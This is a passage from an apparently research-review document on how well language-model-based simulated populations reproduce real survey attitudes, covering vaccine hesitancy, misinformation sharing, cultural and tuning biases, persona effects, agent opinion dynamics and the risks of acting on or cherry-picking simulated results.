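| January–March | About 25% | Llama 3 |
| April–June | Slightly higher | Llama 3 |
| July–September | Over 40% | Gemma 2 |
| October–December | Under 40% | Ministral |

A team that tested these models in the spring would have chosen Llama 3, which then underestimated hesitancy for the rest of the year. The prompts described the vaccine trials, the election and the approval of the first vaccines, but Llama 3's agents didn't become as doubtful as real Americans.

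Khaokaew and colleagues write in their abstract that some models predicted universal vaccine acceptance. Their detailed results are harder to interpret because they define "acceptance" as the share of people who would *not* get vaccinated. They also describe Galactica, an older model trained on scientific text, as too hesitant in all four periods, and Ministral as too hesitant in at least two. The safest reading is that the models erred in both directions, so the study does not prove that language models always overstate support for vaccines.

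The models also differed on which people are hesitant. For each trait, the researchers divided the lowest group's hesitancy rate by the highest group's, so a score of 1 means that all groups have the same rate.

| Model | Race | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Ministral | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

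With Galactica, education made almost no difference to the answers. With Gemma 2, a rate of 80% in one educational group would correspond to about 5% in another. These results can't all be right, and a researcher using only one of the models would have no reason to suspect a problem. For race, the researchers compared the models directly with the survey. Black respondents seem to have been the most hesitant, though the confusion over "acceptance" makes this less certain, and most of the models understated the differences between racial groups.

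Much of the same team later used language models in a simulated epidemic. *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues, 2026) modelled whether people in San Francisco and Atlanta would report flu symptoms to the authorities. The team combined age, gender, race, education and income into 96 types of person, asked four models at least five times what each type would do, and had the agents draw on the stored answers. Income and education had the largest effects on reporting. But the models' answers about vaccines had differed most on those same traits, so the result may depend heavily on which models the team chose.

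A simulation of an epidemic can go wrong even when its totals are right, if the simulated people don't combine beliefs and behaviour as real people do. Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested for this with FluPaths, an American survey of flu vaccination from 2016 to 2020. They divided the real respondents into groups with broadly positive or negative views of vaccination and used these groups in their prompts. The simulated answers mostly had the right overall distributions, but were worse at reproducing how beliefs, perceived risks and behaviour vary together. A classifier, a program trained to sort records into types, could tell the simulated records from real ones.

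These connections matter because health campaigns rely on them. If a simulation has the right share of people who worry about flu and the right share who get vaccinated, but the wrong link between the two, it will wrongly predict how a campaign that made people worry more would affect vaccination. Marciaga and colleagues think the simulated data could help researchers explore ideas, but say it shouldn't replace surveys.

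### Believing and sharing false claims

Misinformation is another natural subject for agent societies, because it spreads from person to person. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (ICWSM, a conference on social media, 2026), Choi, Young and Ferrara studied the individual decisions such a simulation would need. They used surveys of 486 Americans about health, 377 Americans about climate change, and 708 South Koreans about pandemic politics. One claim in the health survey was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals.

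The real participants had said how much they believed each claim and whether they would share it. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, received each person's demographics, attitudes, habits and a description of the people they talk to, and answered the same questions. The researchers measured how closely belief and sharing were related, and how much of the variation in each the profiles could predict.

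| | US health | US climate | South Korean politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief with sharing, real people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of belief with sharing, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief predicted, real people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief predicted, simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |
| Variation in sharing predicted, real people | 19% | 21% | 4% |
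| Variation in sharing predicted, simulated | 86% | 75% | 58% |

The simulated people shared almost exactly what they believed, whereas real people sometimes share things they don't believe, perhaps because a story is funny or shows which side they are on. A simulation of this kind would make fact-checking look too effective, because a simulated person who stopped believing a claim would also stop spreading it.

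The gap between real and simulated people in the table is probably too large, though, because the researchers averaged the answers from all their models for each person before calculating these figures. Averaging removes much of the randomness in individual answers, which makes them easier to predict and strengthens the correlation between belief and sharing. Real people answered only once, so their answers kept that randomness. Analysing each model separately would be fairer, and might still show a large gap.

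The simulated answers also barely reflected people's social circles. Characteristics of the friends and relatives that real people talk to helped to predict both belief and sharing. Removing this information made little or no difference for simulated people, whose answers were explained almost entirely by attitudes such as trust in science. VacSim's agents receive messages from agents they follow, which gives them a source of social influence that these simulated people lacked. But a model that makes little use of a description of someone's friends may still misrepresent how much friends matter.

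The predictions for individuals were better than these problems suggest. For belief in the health claims, the averaged simulation had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real answers. The statistical method trained on real answers predicted 7% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the language models seem to have done nearly as well without seeing any real answers to the questions. Both correlations are low because beliefs about such claims are hard to predict from a profile.

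In the Korean survey, the correlation was 0.32 for belief, slightly higher than for the American health claims, and 0.02 for sharing. The low figure for sharing isn't good evidence that simulations work worse in Korea, because most respondents said they wouldn't share any of the claims, which left little variation to predict. Even the method trained on real answers predicted only 4% of that variation from the profiles. The topics, years and answer scales also differed between the two countries.

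### Health attitudes outside the United States

Few researchers have checked an agent society against health data from outside the United States, and apparently none has done so for vaccine attitudes. VacSim's demographic totals, parties, disease figures and policies are all American, as are the findings about hesitant groups in its prompt. To use it in Kenya, a team would have to replace all of these and find a new temperature, which requires a Kenyan survey of vaccine hesitancy. Keeping the American temperature could make the simulation less accurate, as could any correction borrowed from another country.

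In the widest international comparison of health attitudes, *Implicit bias in digital health*, Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025) had four models answer 42 questions from the World Values Survey 100 times each, mostly without personas, and compared the results with real answers from ten countries. The study didn't simulate a society, and many of the questions measure general values rather than views on health. On average, a model gave the same answer to a question more than 80% of the time. Its answers were usually closer to those of internet users than to those of non-users, and closer to those of people with a university education than to those of people without one.

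These results describe the models' default answers, not how they answer as a particular person. The one small test that used personas was encouraging. When GPT-5 answered as a Lebanese woman over 50, its match with that group rose from 0.32 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about as good as its match with Americans without a persona (0.63).

The study needs repeating before anyone relies on its figures. Gao and colleagues state that they used the latest versions of the models as of May 2024, but none of the four (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3) was available then. In their own table, they list the models' knowledge as extending to the end of 2024. The date may just be a mistake, but readers can't be sure which models produced the answers.

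The closest thing to a non-American test of an agent society comes from Iraq. In 2024, participants at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad played a smartphone game in which an imaginary disease spread between nearby phones. Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *The Epi-LLM Framework*, built agents from the participants' survey answers about health risks and had them play a similar 15-day game. Each day, an agent could earn 5 points by quarantining safely, or 10 or 15 points by staying active and risking infection. An agent that died lost all its points.

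The share of agents in quarantine peaked on the sixth day at between 58% and 65% across four models. The best predictor of an agent's choices was how serious it thought the disease was. Health beliefs and the size of the reward explained little of the behaviour overall, with a score of 0.055 for the agents and 0.072 for the real players. The agents were therefore about as hard to predict as people, unlike the simulated respondents in the misinformation study. This may be because the agents' choices also depended on their health, their points and the number of sick agents around them.

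Ferencz and colleagues also told agents that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom, but the country's name alone didn't produce cultural differences in behaviour. They conclude that researchers have to specify the relevant attitudes. In Wang's European test, by contrast, the country's name accounted for nearly all of the differences between simulated populations. Naming a country may affect what a model says about religion or trust much more than what it does in a game with clear rules and rewards. The Iraqi data come from one university and concern quarantine in a game, not what Iraqis think about vaccines.

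A study from Beijing used real survey answers about health behaviour, but its agents didn't interact. In *From Risk Perception to Behavior*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the demographics and perceived risks of people surveyed in December 2020 and August 2021. The model then predicted how often these people took 11 precautions, such as wearing a mask in lifts or disinfecting parcels. The simulated answers passed the researchers' test for eight precautions when the prompt included no examples of real behaviour, and for nine when it included some.

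That test is very lenient. A precaution passes unless the real and simulated answers differ significantly at the 0.001 level. With 120 real and 120 simulated people, the largest difference that can pass is about

$$1.95\sqrt{\frac{1}{120}+\frac{1}{120}}\approx 0.25$$

The simulation would pass even if 60% of real residents and 36% of simulated ones said they rarely or never disinfected parcels. The test with examples was even easier to pass, because it used a third of the respondents as examples and had fewer people left to compare. With 80 real and 80 simulated residents, a difference of up to 31 points can pass, so the improvement from eight precautions to nine may not mean that the examples helped.

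When the researchers used behaviour from 2020 to predict behaviour in 2021, seven precautions passed under all three levels of local restrictions. Both mask questions failed even this test. Mask-wearing probably depended more than most precautions on the rules and the state of the outbreak at the time, and a health department would most want a forecast under those conditions.

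## Why simulated attitudes drift from real ones

VacSim's agents leaned towards vaccination, possibly because of the models' training text, later tuning or mistakes in the prompts. Each cause needs a different fix. The most useful experiments change one possible cause and hold everything else fixed, although few do this completely.

### Training text

Some populations have written far more of the models' training text than others, especially in English. A model that answers without a persona should therefore lean towards the views of the populations that wrote the most.

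Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured this lean with the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. In the latest version of the study, they told five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer as an average human being, then compared the answers with those of 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's.

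When the prompt named a country, GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. So the model had learned a fairly accurate picture of Jordanian values that the neutral prompt hadn't brought out. But for 19–29% of countries, depending on the model, naming the country left the distance unchanged or increased it. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose to 2.43, and its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. Perhaps the country's name brought out a stereotype, but the study didn't test this.

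Tao and colleagues suggest that the Western lean could come from the training text, the English prompts or the values of American developers. The last is less likely to be the full explanation, because models from other countries lean the same way. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four Chinese models, fell on the side of self-expression values, where most Western countries lie. Chinese developers may still have tuned their models on similar examples. The lean also appears in newer models. When Abels and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B answer as a typical person, it landed among the Catholic European countries, and larger models were not clearly better when the prompt gave only a country.

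A model's exact position on the map is much less meaningful than its general lean. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, about as far as GPT-4o's average distance from a real country. Nguyen and Ahmad also found that a model's answers varied more across repeated runs and rewordings than they differed between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question.

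None of these studies changed the training text. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) comes closest to doing so, by comparing LLaMA-2-Chat with AceGPT-Chat, a version of it with further training in Arabic and English. The study matched 303 Egyptians in the World Values Survey with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. It scored the models on questions that the two people in a pair had answered differently, with partial credit for near misses.

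Extra training on Arabic text raised the match with Egyptians from 46.3 to 47.8 out of 100 and lowered the match with Americans from 63.1 to 52.8. The gap between the countries shrank from 17 points to 5, almost entirely because the match with Americans got worse. The scoring explains some of that decline, since one answer can't exactly match two people who disagree. Further training can also change how well a model follows a persona, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Arabic text.

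### Tuning for helpful and safe answers

A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, can continue a passage in almost any voice. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and, usually, rewarding it for the kinds of answers people prefer. This tends to make its answers consistent and inoffensive, which suits most users but poorly reflects the range of opinion in a divided public.

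*The Limits of Simulated Societies* follows one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through this process. At each stage, the model answered six World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries, using personas that described those people's values. Spread in the table is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, so a spread of 1 means the two vary equally. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US.

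| Stage | Correct answers | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned model with extra survey training | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss of variety happened at the first stage of tuning, when the gap between Western and other countries also opened. Training on real survey answers made the model more accurate but reduced the variety further, to 0.11 for Nigeria. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model trained on survey answers said "never" for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o also said "never" every time. Real Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Developers would want an assistant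 to say "never", but that answer hides the attitudes that a Kenyan campaign against domestic violence needs to know about.

But the base model is a poor standard. Its answers varied more than people's, and it was right less often than a rule that always picks the most common answer (52.6%), so some of the lost spread was probably noise. The study also used each model's single most likely answer. Even a perfect best guess from the persona would have a spread of only about 0.31, because people who share a persona still disagree, but Nigeria's 0.11 is well below that. Raising the temperature to 1 didn't help because it changed only 3.7% of the survey-trained model's answers.

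Tuning damages some kinds of simulation more than others. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In one task, the models answered in their own words as survey participants, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other task, the models directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. The table shows the average share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real results.

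| Model | Answering as people, base | Answering as people, tuned | Estimating, base | Estimating, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Base models were much better than tuned models at answering as people, while tuned models were generally better at estimating. Even the base models' simulated people were barely useful for totals, since giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 27.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, which was used only for estimating, had an error of 14.2%.

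The base models shrank differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model answers as an assistant imagining a Republican, which produces a stereotype, whereas a base model draws more directly on what Republicans have written. A simpler explanation is that tuning just makes output less random, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also couldn't test whether the leading commercial models have the same trade-off, because developers don't release their base versions.

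Other comparisons also find less variety after tuning. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 distinct answers in ten attempts at a question, and the tuned version averaged 3.58. Those questions were factual, though, so some of the convergence may have been on correct answers. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models tend to be more accurate on questions that divide people, and tuned models on questions where most people agree. A tuned model may therefore score very well on a test made up mostly of questions people agree on, but fail on the divisive questions that clients want to understand.

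Tuning also changes which opinions a model expresses, but not always in the same direction. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular sets of example answers and asked them about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same base model on Alpaca instead, a set of machine-written examples, barely changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

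Preference tuning then had little effect on the models' opinions, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets take nearly the same positions. When Bhatia and colleagues used answers with different positions, preference tuning did change the models' opinions. The examples therefore matter more than the tuning itself. However, the models in this study answered without a persona, and the same shifts might be smaller when a model is given one.

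### The language of the prompt

Arabic text reflects more of what Arabic speakers think, so prompting a model in Arabic might produce answers closer to those of Egyptians. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this by giving four models the same personas and questions in English and Arabic. The scores are again out of 100.

| Model | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
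|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

With GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat, each country's own language worked better, by two to three and a half points. LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained on little Arabic, did worse for Egyptians in Arabic. The multilingual model mT0-XXL simulated Americans better in Arabic, which the theory can't explain. Even with each population's own language, GPT-3.5 matched Americans 16 points better than Egyptians. Language was therefore a small part of the problem, at least for these models, which are now very old.

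A model can also be fluent in a language without reflecting the views of its speakers. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested six Google and OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic without mentioning a country, so the language was the only clue to whose views to simulate. Another model then counted the answers for and against, and the researchers compared the totals with real surveys.

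Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also came closer to public opinion in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was negative. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones when they answered in Dutch. Three were closer to American values in Danish, and none were in Portuguese. The researchers don't know why the languages differ, and results from four languages of European origin can't show what would happen in Swahili or Bengali.

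A model's consistency predicted its match with public opinion better than its language skill did, partly because noisy answers can't correlate strongly with anything. If a model's answers to repeated questions correlate at only 0.25, its match with the public can't exceed about 0.5 ($\sqrt{0.25}$), even if its average views are exactly right. A low score for a language can therefore result from unstable answers rather than foreign views. Asking each question more times and averaging the answers would reduce that part of the error.

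### Invented detail in the persona

A persona can introduce errors before the model has answered a single question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, created about a million American personas with six models. They began with real combinations of age, sex, race and state from census data and added detail in three ways:

- The model chose education, income, occupation and similar facts from fixed lists.
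- It also filled in subjective traits, such as political affiliation and leisure interests, in its own words.
- It wrote a free description of the person, based only on the census facts.

The simulated voters moved further left as the model wrote more of their persona details. With Llama 3.1 70B, personas containing only census data came closest to the real 2024 election result, while those the model described freely had the Democrats winning every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models' training text presumably contained those results.

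Li and colleagues also had every model answer under personas that other models had written. The drift remained, so it can't come only from a model's reaction to its own writing. On other subjects, more detailed personas preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no answers from real people to these questions, so they could show that the preferences shifted but not that they shifted away from the public's.

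The invented lives were also too pleasant. As the descriptions became more detailed, they became more positive, with many words such as "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. This cheerfulness may have made the personas more progressive, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Political affiliation is a simpler possible explanation for some of the drift, because a model that invents too many Democrats will predict too many Democratic votes. Adding unemployment and illness to the same life stories, while keeping each persona's party the same, would show how much the tone matters. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, so the drift isn't always progressive.

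### What demographics can't predict

As the NHANES diets showed, people with the same demographics can differ widely, which limits what a persona can predict. In an early study, *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten datasets in which people judged short texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness. The judges' recorded characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variation in their judgments. If a persona explains 10%, the typical error is only about 5% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for everyone, because $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$.

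Background and political attitudes explained 72% of the variation in how people voted in the 2012 American presidential election. Hu and Collier found that personas helped language models more on survey questions where such facts mattered more. The best model captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on real answers could explain. This helps explain why election studies made the method look promising, and why Taday Morocho and colleagues found no overall benefit from personas on a wider range of questions.

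But the weak link between demographics and attitudes explains errors about individuals much better than errors about groups. Averaging over a group removes most of the personal variation, and the group's real average may still differ clearly from those of other groups. *Necessary for What?*, a November 2026 audit, tested whether models use the information they receive. Each of 11 open-weight models saw eight real answers from an American and predicted that person's answers to other questions. The prompt also included either the person's own 15-field profile, a randomly chosen person's profile, or no profile. A regression trained on other people's answers received the same information.

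Using a person's own profile reduced the typical model's error for individuals by only 3% in a Pew survey and 1% in a second survey. For national totals, a stranger's profile helped about as much as the person's own. The right profile was clearly necessary only for comparisons between groups. The table shows how many real group differences of at least five points the typical model reproduced in the Pew survey.

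| Profile in the prompt | How the researchers grouped the answers | Real differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | By the real person's group | 22.6% |
| The person's own | By the real person's group | 41.8% |
| A stranger's | By the real person's group | 11.6% |
| A stranger's | By the profile in the prompt | 36% |

The last row shows that the models mostly answered from the label. In reality, people with incomes above $100,000 were 45 points more likely than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. When the researchers shuffled the profiles, the models' answers differed by 51 points between people labeled "rich" and people labeled "modest", but by only 2 points between people who actually had those incomes. A company could therefore show that its simulation reproduces known group differences even if it captured nothing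 about the people in it.

Which fields the profile included mattered more than how many. Cutting it from 15 fields to ten lowered the share of differences reproduced only from 41.8% to 40.0%, but removing religion lowered the share for differences between religious groups from 23% to 13%. Adding detail about an invented person made the results less accurate, and personas with nine fields had larger errors for totals and groups than prompts with no profile.

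With the same information about respondents, the regression missed 19% of the real group differences, and the typical language model missed 55%. Most of what the models missed was therefore predictable from the prompt, so a lack of information can't be the main reason for their errors. The regression did have an advantage, because it had learned from other people's answers to the same question.

The models also produced differences about a fifth of their real size, whereas Grief-Albert and colleagues found that tuned models doubled them in the same Pew survey. The prompts probably explain much of the contrast. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave only one trait, such as "Republican", so it dominated the answer, while the prompts in *Necessary for What?* included 14 other fields and eight answers. Chae and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. Models caricatured countries when the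 prompt named only the country, and flattened the differences between them when the personas were detailed.

### Agents that influence one another

When AI personas talk to each other, their conversations can add further errors. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) measured how much an agent's opinion shifts in response to a neighbour's. Each agent had an opinion between 0 and 100 and saw a neighbour's. Yang varied the neighbour's opinion and calculated how far the agent's new opinion moved for each point of change. This ratio, the coupling gain, was 0.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. In the two models with a published comparison, a bare number had nearly the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, so the agents seem to have treated that opinion more as evidence than as the view of a person.

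A standard model of opinion change shows what such numbers would mean if agents also kept some attachment to their first opinion:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\gamma\,\bar x_{\text{neighbours}}+(1-\gamma)\,x_i^{\text{first}}$$

Two agents who start at 20 and 80 end up 44 points apart if the coupling gain $\gamma$ is 0.15, but only 24 points apart if it is 0.43.

Actual groups of agents didn't follow this pattern. Agents based on Claude and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to persuade one to one, but when six of them debated in writing, their opinions ended an average of 3 to 5 points apart. Agents based on the other three models stayed 59 to 76 points apart. Agents based on some models may yield to a group much more readily than to one neighbour, so a researcher who wants to know whether a simulated town will converge has to test groups rather than pairs.

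Agents can also reach agreement because the model is already biased towards one answer. To detect this, Yang started groups at different average opinions and looked at where they finished. On nuclear power, remote work and two similar subjects, the average hardly moved, as expected if the agents were simply converging on their starting average. But agreement with the claim that vaccines are harmful fell by 28 points with Claude and 27 with GPT-5.5, compared with only 6.5 with DeepSeek and 0.4 with Gemini. A vaccine simulation built on Claude or GPT-5.5 could therefore appear to show conversation reducing hesitancy when the agents are returning to the model's default answer.

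None of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour, so the agents polarised only when Yang told them to favour views like their own. With that instruction, the gap between two opposed communities persisted, but without it the gap roughly halved. Polarisation of this kind comes from the researcher's instructions, and some of the polarisation in VacSim may have too. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes more mixed results in earlier work, with consensus in some simulated networks and polarisation or echo chambers in others.

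Yang had no human groups for comparison, but *DEBATE* (2025) does. Its 2,788 participants discussed issues in 697 groups of four and reported their private opinions before and after. Agents playing these participants agreed with one another faster than the people had, and their opinions converged too much. Fine-tuning brought the agents closer to human behaviour, but they still did worse when they had to generate a whole discussion than when they could see what the real people had said. The discussions were short and the groups were small, so we can't tell from them whether a simulated country would drift in the same way over months.

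### Which causes researchers can remove

Researchers can remove errors caused by prompts by taking party and religion from a survey instead of letting a model invent them, leaving out decorative life stories, and averaging answers over several wordings. Naming the country usually helps too, but the results for Finland and Taiwan show that researchers need to check whether it does.

Other causes need new data. The personas that Abels and colleagues built from local people's values helped most in countries such as Ghana. The fine-tuned agents in *DEBATE* suggest that better training can reduce false agreement. Developers could also tune models on examples with a wider range of opinions, but most researchers can't do this with the leading commercial models.

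More survey data won't restore variety if the training reward favors the most common answer. In one experiment in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a model received a reward equal to the share of real people who had given the same answer. Suppose people split 60 to 40. A model that copies the split gets an average reward of 0.52 ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), while one that always gives the majority answer gets 0.60. With this reward, the spread of the model's answers fell from 0.70 to 0.21.

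Researchers may never be able to simulate every individual's views accurately, because people with the same profile can still differ. Two 40-year-old Orthodox men in Ethiopia who are equally traditional and equally trusting can disagree about politics because they have had different experiences. A good simulation might reproduce how often such men disagree, but researchers would have to ask the men themselves to find out which of them holds which view.

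## How the gap can bias decisions and serve manipulation

A wrong simulated answer does harm when somebody acts on it. A health agency may believe it and spend money badly, or a campaign may use it to mislead people. News organisations have already published simulated answers as polls, and researchers have measured how much the choice of settings can change a result. Critics expect simulated answers to damage public decisions, but there is much less evidence of that.

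### An agency that trusts its simulation

Suppose a region has a majority group of 800,000 adults and a minority group of 200,000. A health agency has $2.6 million to spend on reducing vaccine hesitancy and uses a simulated population to plan the campaign. The simulation gets the region's overall level of hesitancy right but understates the difference between the groups.

| | Majority | Minority | Whole region |
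|---|---|---|---|
| Really hesitant | 20% (160,000) | 50% (100,000) | 26% (260,000) |
| Hesitant in the simulation | 25% (200,000) | 30% (60,000) | 26% (260,000) |

The error then spreads from one decision to the next:

1. The agency compares the simulation with an older survey that published only a regional total. Both give 26%, so it trusts the simulation.
2. It budgets $10 for every simulated hesitant person, which sends $2 million to the majority and $600,000 to the minority. For each person who is really hesitant, that is $12.50 in the majority and $6 in the minority.
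3. It tests messages on the same simulated people. Hesitant members of the majority outnumber those of the minority by more than three to one in the simulation, so the winning message answers the majority's worries.
4. After the campaign, it runs the simulation again, sees little hesitancy in the minority and carries on as before.

There seems to be no documented case of a health agency doing this. But the kind of error that could lead to it is well documented. Pew found especially large errors for Black adults, and a ranking of policies by total hesitancy, like VacSim's, wouldn't reveal them. If a simulation instead exaggerated the minority's hesitancy, the agency would spend money where it wasn't needed, and the group would look more hostile to vaccines than it is.

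A simulation can differ from a survey without being wrong, because people can be wrong about what they will do. Fortune (2026) reports an example from Ned Koh, a founder of the simulation company Aaru. In a survey by the accountancy firm EY, 82% of people said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%, and Aaru's simulation gave roughly 40%. This is a single question, chosen by a company with a product to sell. Still, an agency that wants to know how many people will turn up for a vaccine should check its simulation against clinic records as well as surveys.

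### Fairness checks on simulated people

A new questionnaire or selection test can also be tried on simulated people to see whether it treats groups equally. *Plausible but Not Valid* lists such bias audits among the near-term uses of the method.

American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a hiring test needs scrutiny if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of another's. If 60% of one group and 42% of another would pass a test, the ratio is 0.70 and the test fails the check. But if the employer tries the test on simulated applicants who show only half of the real gap, the pass rates become 55.5% and 46.5%, the ratio rises to 0.84, and the employer wrongly concludes that the test is acceptable.

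The Lithuanian data in *Plausible but Not Valid* are mixed on how likely this is. Changing a persona's job between managerial and non-managerial moved its answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. For education, the simulated change was 0.33 and the real difference 0.44. Changing gender moved the answers by only 0.06. These results are fairly good, but the human sample was too small to detect most small differences between groups, and the researchers didn't vary ethnic origin or disability. The harm is still a prediction, since nobody seems to have documented an unfair system that passed a check of this kind.

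### Simulated answers that become evidence

A simulated result can also mislead people who had no part in producing it. Simulated respondents are easy to generate in large numbers, so a simulation can dominate the result when a reviewer combines it with a real survey. Suppose 50% of people support a policy in a survey of 1,000, and 70% of "respondents" support it in a simulation of 10,000. If the reviewer weights the studies by sample size, the combined figure is 68%.

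Adding more simulated studies wouldn't help much, because studies that use similar models and data tend to share the same errors. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) gives this as a reason for keeping simulated results out of its polling averages. The site also warns of a loop in which simulations and polls draw on each other and the public's actual opinion gets lost.

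Training data could create a similar loop. If a later model is trained on simulated answers that somebody published as survey results, it may repeat an earlier model's mistakes, and the two models' agreement will look like confirmation. This effect is hypothetical, but invented survey figures have already reached chatbots. In October 2026, Wedgewood Polls, a firm that had published its first poll only that June, admitted fabricating data. *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that several major aggregators had picked up its numbers and that the firm had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. The chatbots may have found the figures through web searches rather than training.

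### Choosing the settings that give the wanted answer

All of these mistakes can happen without bad intent. But a sponsor that wants a particular answer can also run a simulation under several reasonable settings and publish the result it likes best.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much room this leaves. The study used 85 real people who had answered two psychological questionnaires. One measured how strongly they believed that people get what they deserve, and the other compared their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated the same people with nine models, varying four things:

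- the model
- its temperature or reasoning effort
- how much demographic information it received
- whether the questions came all at once, one questionnaire at a time or singly.

This gave 252 combinations. Among the real people, the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong link between the attitudes, no link, or a link in the opposite direction. The closest match came from GPT-3.5 with full demographics and one question at a time, but the match depended on the temperature setting.

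| Temperature | Simulated correlation (real: 0.26) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

Some of this variation is noise, because 85 people is a very small sample for estimating a correlation. By a rough calculation, chance alone could spread this many results from about −0.1 to 0.5. The observed range is about twice as wide, so the settings probably matter too. The average over all settings was 0.21, close to the real figure, so a researcher who reported every result would have misled readers much less than one who reported only a favourite.

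Settings that work well for one purpose can also fail at another. In Cummins's data, the settings that ranked people best by their belief in a just world tended to produce larger errors in the correlation between the two attitudes. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise a good score on one measure to a client who needs accuracy on another.

Cummins then repeated the most demanding test by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 predicted a missing survey answer from a person's other answers. He used 500 people and 66 combinations of settings, 53 of which gave usable results. The simulated relationships between answers correlated with the real ones at anywhere from 0.23 to 0.84, so a supporter and a sceptic could each have taken a favourable result from the same data. The correlation in the original GPT-3 simulation was 0.72. The best result came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model than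 most of the others.

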